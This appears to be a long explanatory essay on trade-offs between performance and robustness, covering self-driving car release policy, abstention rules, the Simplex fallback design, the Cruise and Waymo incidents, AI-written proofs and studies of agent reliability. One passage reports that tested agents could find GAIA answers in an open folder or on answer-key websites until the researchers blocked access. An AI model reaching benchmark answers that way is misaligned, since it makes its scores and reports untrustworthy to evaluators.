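All these rules make it harder to release a dangerous system, but keeping a useful one off the market can also kill people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that quantifies this trade-off. They compared policies for releasing self-driving cars in 500 possible futures, which differed in how fast the cars improve and how fast people adopt them, among other things.

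| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10 percent safer | Nearly perfect |
| Years until 80 percent of miles are driverless | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes a report that compared releasing the cars early with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. The report found that early release saved more lives in the long run in every future examined, and in the short run in nearly all of them.

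Kalra and Groves argue that cars on the road learn faster because they encounter more situations. But in the table's early-release future, the cars are about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035, only five years before the late release. Most of the difference in deaths therefore seems to come from how long people take to replace their cars. If so, waiting would lead to many deaths even if developers could improve the cars just as quickly with small test fleets.

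The argument depends on the cars being 10 percent safer when they are released. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars covered a tenth of all miles, a 10 percent improvement would save about 370 lives a year, but cars 10 percent more dangerous would cause about 370 more deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20 percent improvement in the death rate would take 11 billion miles of driving. Showing a 10 percent improvement would take roughly four times as many, which is well over a hundred times the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. A regulator who applied the 10 percent rule strictly to deaths would wait a very long time for proof. Kalra acknowledged this problem, telling RAND that nobody yet knew how to tell when cars had reached a given level of safety.

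Kalra also warned that one crash could provoke a backlash that stops the whole industry, and concluded that the right time for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. So far, the damage from such crashes has been narrower. Cruise stopped its driverless service after its 2023 accident, but Waymo kept expanding. (Kalra's husband was a co-founder of the self-driving company Nuro at the time of the study. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his companies had influenced it.)

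The choice has also been less stark than in the model. Waymo started with a small fleet, and its early record was much better than human drivers'. A gradual release lets a company save some lives early and limits the harm if the cars turn out worse than expected, although it delays the larger benefits.

### Who bears the risk

A different reply is that the total number of deaths is the wrong measure. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a marked crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He doubts that the public would accept this. In a second example, passengers face no risk, but the risk to pedestrians triples. Since pedestrians account for roughly 7,000 of the 40,000 deaths, the total would still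 fall by nearly half, but people who can't afford the rides would be in more danger.

These examples are deliberately extreme, and what the public would accept isn't necessarily what is right. But they show that a single cost ratio leaves out who gets hurt and whether that person gains anything from the system. Koopman doubts that better weights would help, because any weighting lets one group's safety outweigh another's. He prefers a list of minimum requirements, all of which a car must meet. The car should be no worse than human drivers overall, shouldn't shift risk onto any identifiable group, and should obey traffic laws unless there is a good reason not to.

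Koopman agrees with RAND that cars needn't be perfect, and that once they are no worse than human drivers overall, they shouldn't be delayed just to improve the average. But he also sets other minimum requirements, and a car can't make up for failing one by being safer in other ways. A car that saved thousands of lives but put cyclists at slightly greater risk would therefore fail. Regulators could reduce this problem by allowing small increases in risk, and Koopman objects only to a "substantive" increase.

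Each added requirement also needs its own evidence, which has to come from fewer crashes than are used to calculate the overall average. For example, Waymo's record with cyclists was still inconclusive after 50 million miles, and only the much longer record since then shows a clear improvement. A regulator who had required that evidence before allowing any driverless service could never have obtained it, because it came from running the service.

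## Is doing nothing safe, and can a fallback give both?

Recht told Beyer that the most robust system does nothing. That fits the parked delivery robot, whose spread was zero. From here on, though, robustness means a good worst case, and in that sense the remark holds only where inaction is harmless. Stopping is a nuisance in a lift between floors but catastrophic in an aircraft in flight. A sepsis alarm that never sounds raises no false alerts, but it misses every patient with sepsis.

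Designers can instead build a system that runs normally but switches to a simpler fallback action when its uncertainty is high or it is close to a limit. Ideally, it performs as well as a bold design in ordinary conditions and no worse than a cautious one in the worst case. This works only if the system switches in time and the fallback is safe.

### Declining to answer

A classifier can decline a case and pass it to a person. In 1957 C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, published the best rule for deciding when to decline. If declining is a fraction *d* as bad as an error, the machine should answer only when its chance of error is below *d*. For instance, if needing a second look by a doctor is a twentieth as bad as a wrong diagnosis, the threshold is 5 percent. The rule picks the less bad option in every case, so no other rule does better on average, provided the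 machine estimates its chance of error correctly.

In an invented set of 1,000 cases, the classifier has a 1 percent chance of error on 700, 10 percent on 200 and 40 percent on 100. The last four columns show the total loss for different values of *d*, where each error counts as 1.

| Cases answered | Errors | Error rate on those answered | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.05 | *d* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
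| 1,000 | 67 | 6.7% | **67** | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| 900 | 27 | 3.0% | 77 | **47** | 32 | 27.5 |
| 700 | 7 | 1.0% | 157 | 67 | **22** | 8.5 |
| None | 0 | – | 500 | 200 | 50 | **5** |

The first two columns show a Pareto frontier between answering more cases and making fewer errors. Declining the hardest 100 cases avoids 0.4 errors per case, but declining the next 200 avoids only 0.1 per case. Doing nothing is the best policy only when declining a case is less than a hundredth as bad as making an error.

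*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. It proposes that test questions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

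which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.9 therefore goes with a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) This is Chow's rule in another form. Compared with a right answer, declining loses 1 point and a mistake loses 10, so the model should answer only if its chance of error is below a tenth.

Most tests don't work this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only help a model's score. They also point out that it is easy to build a model that never invents facts, by giving it a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers and having it decline everything else. For most purposes, such a model would be almost as useless as Recht's idle system, though also almost as robust.

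Models decline some questions without being told when to. In an experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B, a fairly small model from Google, tended to decline only when its confidence was below about 39 percent. By the formula above, that threshold would suit a test with a penalty of about 0.6 points for a wrong answer. It is far too low for medical advice and too high for a quiz with no penalty.

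### When the confidence is wrong

Chow's rule depends on estimated chances of error, which can be wrong when conditions change. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and the classifier's real error rate on its 700 easiest cases rises from 1 to 15 percent while its stated confidence stays at 99 percent. With *d* at 0.05, the classifier still answers all 700 and now makes 105 errors. The total loss rises from 22 to 120, compared with 50 for declining everything. A stricter threshold would help only if the wrong answers still had lower confidence than the right ones.

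This worry is realistic. The eye-disease model's risk estimates became less trustworthy on a new type of camera. A model that relies on a shortcut can also be very confident when the shortcut fails. For example, it may confidently label a cow on sand as a camel. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar questions among the causes of confident errors in language models. So abstention works well for cases that are hard in a familiar way, such as a blurred photograph, but protects much less against conditions the designer didn't foresee.

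### The Simplex architecture

A moving machine often has no time to consult a person. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an automatic fallback for such machines, the Simplex architecture. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller, which may be too complex to verify;
- a backup controller, simple enough for engineers to prove how it behaves;
- a monitor that decides which of the two controls the machine.

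Before the machine is used, engineers calculate its recovery region, the set of states from which the backup is certain to bring it back to safety. While the machine runs, the monitor measures its state at regular intervals and calculates every state it could reach by the next check, whatever the main controller does. If all those states are inside the recovery region, the main controller stays in charge. If not, the backup takes over at once, because by the next check it may be too late. The main controller can resume when the machine is well inside the region again.

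The safety proof requires no assumptions about the main controller, so engineers can use a neural network. They can retrain it without losing the guarantee, whereas retraining weakens the evidence from ordinary testing.

An invented balancing machine shows what this costs. Its lean, *x*, changes at the rate *x* + *u* + *w*, where *u* is the motor's effort, between −1 and 1, and *w* is a push from the wind. Left alone, the machine falls faster the more it leans. With no wind, full effort can bring it back from any lean below 1, but at 1 the motor only just cancels the fall. If the wind can push with a strength of up to *W*, and the checks are *T* seconds apart, the backup has to take over once the lean reaches

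2e^(−*T*) − 1 − *W*.

| Time between checks | Switching point, no wind | Switching point, wind up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (continuous) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.21 | 0.01 |

With checks every 0.1 seconds and some wind, the main controller can use only 61 percent of the range recoverable in still air. With checks every 0.5 seconds it can use almost none, and the backup would run the machine nearly all the time. Many of the switches to the backup would also be unnecessary, because the monitor is designed for the worst case, in which the main controller pushes outward at full strength, and a good controller rarely does that. If the designer could rule out outward pushes, the limit in still air with checks every 0.1 seconds would rise from 0.81 to 0.90. But the designer would then be trusting unverified software, unless a separate device blocked such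 pushes.

So a fallback can give high performance in the middle of the operating range and a guaranteed worst case at its edge, but it sacrifices performance in the band in between. Faster checks or a stronger motor make that band narrower.

The guarantee also depends on the assumed disturbances. If the wind blows steadily at 0.4 instead of the 0.2 in the proof, and the backup takes over at 0.61, the lean keeps growing even at full effort, and the machine falls.

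Finally, the backup needs a known safe state to aim for. For the balancing machine, this is standing upright. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup has to keep flying it, perhaps less efficiently. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had sophisticated, newly designed software for normal flight control and a backup with control laws based on the older 747's.

### What is a safe state for a car?

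A car can stop, but where and when it stops matters. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that a failing self-driving car should reach. A filing by Cruise (2024) to California's utilities regulator describes how the company's cars selected one after a malfunction.

| Level | What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something harmless | Finishes its shift |
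| 2 | Part of a safety system, with enough capability left | Completes the trip, under stricter limits if needed, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | Enough to put normal driving at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | The whole main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

Stopping in the lane is the simplest action and needs the least working equipment, but it may leave the car in moving traffic. Pulling over leaves the car in a better place, but the car must be able to detect the road's edge and nearby objects. After a collision, Cruise's software also had to choose between stopping at once and pulling over.

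### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against a red signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 miles per hour. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane, which hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, a quarter of a second after it began to brake. In an analysis included in Cruise's filing, Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that an attentive human driver would probably not have avoided this second collision either.

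The car stopped less than two seconds after the impact, but within a tenth of a second it started moving again to pull over, and it dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. If it had stayed where it stopped, its response might have counted as a success.

Exponent traced this to a wrong estimate of where she was. To locate an impact, the software used the object's last tracked position. Just before the collision, only the woman's raised leg was in view of the laser sensors that the system relied on, and the tracking was poor. The software therefore classified a frontal collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the software didn't accept the position because of an error in its map.

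As a precaution, Cruise's designers had the collision software treat every object as a person unless it was a vehicle or similarly large. It therefore made no difference that the car had partly lost track of what she was, but the precaution couldn't make up for the car's error about her location.

The car finally stopped when a cruder check found that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and ordered an immediate stop, and the car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Cruise accepted Exponent's explanation, which matched its own analysis, and recalled the software. According to the recall statement in Autonomous Vehicle International, the fault could make a car try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after a crash. Doing nothing would have been the safer fallback in this case.

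### The San Francisco power cut

Two years later, robotaxis caused a problem by stopping. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, as eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025) reports. Videos described in Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

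According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day. But a car sometimes requests a confirmation check before it goes. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in stages. Meanwhile, city officials were urging residents to stay off the streets to leave room for emergency services.

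Such a fallback can fail suddenly. Suppose a team can answer ten requests a minute and normally receives two, so cars rarely wait. If a power cut raises that to 15 a minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes half an hour to reach the front. Each car follows a sensible rule that works well in tests with one car or in a small power cut. The rule fails when many cars need help for the same reason, much as errors with a common cause don't cancel in Recht's sum of coin tosses.

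Stopped cars can also block each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that this had happened with some robotaxis, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. It suggested that this would be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". The company therefore expected less hesitant cars to improve the worst case for the city. That is plausible for a power cut, but an earthquake might also damage the roads, and a decisive car could then be more dangerous than a hesitant one. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi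 Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

The Cruise car should have stayed where it was after the collision, while many of the Waymo cars should have kept moving during the power cut. No single action is safe for a car in every situation, so a designer can't avoid the problem of perception by choosing a simple fallback.

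### The falling price of proof

Engineers have kept backup controllers simple partly because proving properties of software took so much work. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years. The proof took 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, or about 23 for each line of code.

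AI has greatly lowered this cost. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The libraries come from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

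A proof of this kind covers the worst case, which testing can't. By the rule of three, a million random inputs without a crash show that fewer than about three in a million random inputs cause one. That doesn't rule out an attack if the attacker can search for an input that causes a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes to 239 test programs. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to ever test individually.

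People don't have to trust an AI to use the proofs it writes. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense while searching for a proof, because a small, separately verified program checks every step and rejects invalid proofs.

The comparison with seL4 makes the new project look somewhat stronger than it is. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas Claude proved that the test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library could pass and still return wrong answers. The proofs also apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, note that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They work for a company that sells verification, but argue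 that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

If proofs were easier to produce, a Simplex design could improve in both performance and robustness. Engineers could verify a more capable backup, which could recover from more situations and so let the main controller keep running in more of them. They could also prove that the monitor's code always switches at a lean of 0.61. But they could not prove from the code that the wind will never push harder than 0.2, or that the sensor measures the lean correctly.

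The Cruise collision shows that a property engineers can prove may not be the one that matters. Exponent found no evidence of a software or hardware fault that could have contributed to the collision. Engineers might well have been able to prove that the car always pulls over after an impact classified as coming from the side, and the proof would have held that night. But safety depended on the car never moving with a person underneath it. That property is easy to state in words, and the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. Proving it, however, would require specifying mathematically which camera images show a person under a car, and nobody knows how to do that.

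## Have more capable AI systems become more repeatable?

In 2015 Recht used robustness to mean repeatable behaviour, and in 2026 he still doubted that AI systems would gain it just by becoming more capable. AI agents offer a way to check, because they have become far more capable since 2024. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or an airline's booking system. If repeatability competes with performance, the more accurate agents should be less repeatable. If the same improvements bring both, the two should rise together. Repeatability could also improve more slowly than accuracy.

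### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers, who work at Princeton University, took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide it into four dimensions:

- consistency: whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions;
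- robustness: how well its accuracy holds up when conditions change;
- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its success;
- safety: how often it breaks rules, and how much harm that does.

Robustness here is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, so an agent that falls from 80 to 72 percent scores 0.9. A high score means a small relative drop in accuracy, not necessarily good performance in the worst case.

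The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the remaining 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded each instruction in five ways, changed the names and formats of the data that the tools return, and made tools fail with 20 percent probability. After each task the agent rated its own confidence. Another language model then checked the agents' work for broken rules and judged how serious each violation was.

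The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has a separate score because an average would hide the disasters an agent causes 1 percent of the time if it behaves well the other 99 percent.

### Consistent success and consistent failure

To measure the consistency of outcomes, the researchers take the share *p* of an agent's runs on a task that succeed, and average this over all tasks:

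(2*p* − 1)².

The value is 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that solves every task in three runs out of five is 60 percent accurate and scores 0.04. An agent that always solves the same 60 percent of tasks and never solves the rest is equally accurate but scores 1. The second agent is much easier to work with, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

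With only five runs per task, though, an agent with a true 60 percent chance of success on every task would average about 0.23 instead of 0.04, because on some tasks the runs would agree by luck.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, has results for all 15 agents. The table shows results for five of them, averaged over the two sets of tasks. Calibration and discrimination are parts of predictability.

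| Accuracy (%) | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 74.6 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 66.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 50.3 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 16.7 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

The least accurate agent has almost the same outcome consistency as the most accurate one because it nearly always fails. The least consistent of the 15 agents succeeds about half the time.

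Some of this pattern comes from how consistency is measured. Suppose the chance of success at one task rises from 0 to 50 to 100 percent over successive models. Their consistency falls from 1 to 0 and then returns to 1. A model that has just begun to solve a task therefore scores as less consistent than an older model that always fails.

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they know more ways to solve a task. Smaller models' consistent failure probably explains some of their consistency in outcomes, but not all of it. The full consistency score also covers which actions an agent takes, in what order and at what cost, and several weak agents do well on these too. If larger models do vary more because they have more options, there would be a trade-off between capability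 and repeatability, though varied steps matter little to a user who only needs the right result.

### A lag, with some joint progress

Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92, so the data show no general trade-off between them. But reliability lags behind accuracy. The most accurate agent makes about three quarters fewer errors than the least accurate one, while its reliability score is still about half as far from perfect as the other's.

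Rabanser and colleagues found the same lag across 24 months of model releases. Accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. When they added newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

Even the small gains in reliability may partly reflect gains in accuracy. Nearly four fifths of the difference in reliability between the least and the most accurate agent comes from predictability. Predictability is measured by the Brier score, here one minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (0 or 1). An agent that is always completely confident gets a score equal to its accuracy, so its score can rise without the agent getting better at judging its own limits. The correlation with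 accuracy is only 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness, and with 15 agents a correlation of 0.31 could easily be due to chance.

Predictability has improved unevenly. Calibration, the match between average confidence and average success, is much better in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks will fail, has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. An agent that is 70 percent confident about every task and succeeds on 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which tasks it will fail. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the most accurate agent in the table scores 0.54. Discrimination matters for fallbacks because an agent that should pass doubtful cases to a person has to be able to identify them.

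The agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats. They coped less well with reworded instructions, which was also where they differed most from one another. As with the image models, an agent could lose less accuracy and still score lower. When instructions were reworded, one agent fell from 50.3 percent accuracy to about 48 percent, while another fell from 74.6 percent to about 63 percent.

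Safety and accuracy have improved together. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common problem.

### How far to trust these results

The study covers only two sets of tasks. One of them, τ-bench, has just 26 tasks, so a single task that changes from five successes to a three–two split lowers the benchmark's outcome consistency by almost 0.04. Consistency also depends heavily on the kind of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on one set and 0.84 on the other. That gap is wider than the gap between the highest and lowest average consistency among the 15 agents.

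The comparison may also be slightly unfair to newer models. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever they could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, don't have this setting, so they ran at their defaults. Some of their variation may therefore come from randomness that the older models did not have. Even so, reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, though their reliability grew more slowly than their accuracy.

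The team has corrected two problems since the first version. The original formula gave a consistency of zero to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree, a mistake that four readers pointed out. Agents could also find the answers to GAIA questions in a folder left open to them or on websites that host the answer key, and the team blocked access to both. The dashboard still has no results for models as recent as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the lag may have changed.

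### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues maintain that all four dimensions are "independent of raw capability". They accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but consider this no practical reason to work only on accuracy, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and people keep designing harder ones.

The formula for outcome consistency shows how accurate an agent must be for the objection to hold. An agent with average accuracy *a* scores at least (2*a* − 1)², and it scores exactly that if its chance of success is the same on every task.

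| Accuracy (%) | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 80 | 0.36 |
| 90 | 0.64 |
| 95 | 0.81 |
| 99 | 0.96 |

At 80 percent accuracy, then, an agent may be very consistent or hardly consistent at all, and a buyer has to test it to find out. At 99 percent there is little left to test, at least under unchanged conditions. (High accuracy on the original wording doesn't guarantee anything about a reworded request.)

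Accuracy and reliability are "independent" in that accuracy doesn't determine reliability at today's levels, but the word is too strong because in agents the two rise together so closely. On any fixed set of tasks, enough capability should eventually bring consistency. But people change the tasks they give agents, and if they always move on to ones that the newest models have only just begun to solve, their agents could remain inconsistent on those tasks indefinitely while becoming dependable on all the older ones.

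Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who asks for new ideas doesn't want the same list every time, so more consistency would make the system perform worse for them. The designer can often adjust this trade-off by changing the temperature.

### Succeeding every time

A company that lets an agent handle refunds unsupervised needs it to succeed every time, which is much harder than succeeding usually. If an agent has a 90 percent chance on a task, the chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is

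0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

An agent with a 90 percent chance of solving any task on each independent attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts, but it will also fail at least once in more than half of such runs. A demonstration that shows only the best of several attempts can therefore make the agent look flawless. An agent that always solved the same 90 percent of tasks would have the same average accuracy, but it would solve those tasks on all eight attempts.

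Errors also build up within a task. If each action is right 96 percent of the time and a task takes 50 actions, the agent completes it without an error only 13 percent of the time. Raising that to 90 percent would require each action to be right 99.8 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task, so it underestimates how often agents succeed if they can notice and correct their mistakes.

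How much these failures matter depends on whether a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants are widely used even though they are unreliable, because programmers review the code they write. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working unsupervised.

The same calculation applies to robots. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. If that is the chance of success for each part, and failures are independent, the robot would get through 50 parts without a failure only 13 percent of the time. That might be acceptable on a production line where a worker can put a dropped part back, but not for a robot that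 lifts patients.

General-purpose language models are further behind at physical tasks. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave them a simulated humanoid and ten tasks, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The model could reach that total by succeeding every time on six tasks and almost never on the other four, or by succeeding about 61 percent of the time on all ten. Its outcome consistency could therefore be anywhere from about 0.05 to nearly 1. Neither success rate shows whether repeatability has kept up with performance.

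### Longer tasks at higher success rates

The evaluator METR measures an AI agent's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from task length. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which it is 80 percent.

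A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length can still get the same result on every attempt at many of them. GPT-5 has a 50 percent horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of one and a half to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This gives an outcome consistency of roughly 0.67 to 0.81 on the Princeton measure, whereas a model with an even chance of success on every task would score near zero.

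The 80 percent horizon is much shorter than the 50 percent horizon. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of about 5.5. METR's first measurements of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 and a half hours at 50 percent and 63 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of about 14.

These ratios imply a delay between when models first complete a task half the time and when they complete it four times in five. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A ratio of 5.5 is about two and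 a half doublings, so if both horizons grow at that rate, the delay is about nine months. With a ratio of 14, it is nearly 14 months.

METR reports that the two horizons have followed very similar trends and expects the same at higher success rates. If so, capability and repeatability on a given task are improving together, though repeatability lags. The lag gets much longer as the required success rate rises. METR's type of curve, fitted to the two GPT-5 figures, puts the 99 percent horizon at about half a minute, roughly two and a half years behind the 50 percent horizon. That figure is only an illustration, since METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

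Even the published horizons are uncertain. METR later corrected an error in its method. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The rise in the ratio from 5.5 to 14 may therefore be noise. In a March analysis, METR (2026) suggested that 80 percent horizons should perhaps be about 20 percent longer, but couldn't rule out any increase from 0 to 50 percent.

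Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the models. A small gain in skill can therefore greatly lengthen an 80 percent horizon in that range, but it lengthens a horizon of several hours much less. Estimates of how fast horizons grow are more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

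### The price of identical output

For one kind of repeatability, engineers can state the cost in seconds. Language models give varying answers partly because they choose words at random, but they still vary at temperature zero, when they should always choose the likeliest next token (a word or part of one). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change the result:

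- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0;
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the fastest way to add up the numbers in the model's calculations depends on the size of the batch. The answer to one person's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. In a test at temperature zero, the lab asked a large model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

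The lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all thousand answers came out the same. The change made the program slower because it could no longer pick the fastest method for each batch. With a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55. Some improvements reduced that to 42 seconds, about 62 percent longer than normal.

Engineers soon reduced the slowdown. Less than two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 percent for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, but still recommended the setting mainly for debugging. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, this approach forced all eleven to use the slower method, and total output fell by 56 percent. *CoRun*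 (2026) keeps the ordinary fast calculations and controls the size of the batches instead, which gave 15 to 324 percent more output than the lab's approach. *EigenAI* (2026) reports an added delay of 1.8 percent with specially written calculations and a fixed set of software.

These figures come from different models and machines, so they don't form a single trend, and some of the faster systems may guarantee less. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular program, by comparing the models' raw scores for the next token. Most of the modes passed every test on one small model, but all of them failed some tests on another. In one mode, none of 90 comparisons matched when the server split up the prompt differently. Qin and colleagues also built a system with a machine-checked proof of repeatability, which passed all 5,488 comparisons.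 It produced text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's repeatable modes but more slowly than the default modes of either program, so, as with the control systems, better engineering reduced the trade-off between repeatability and speed without removing it.

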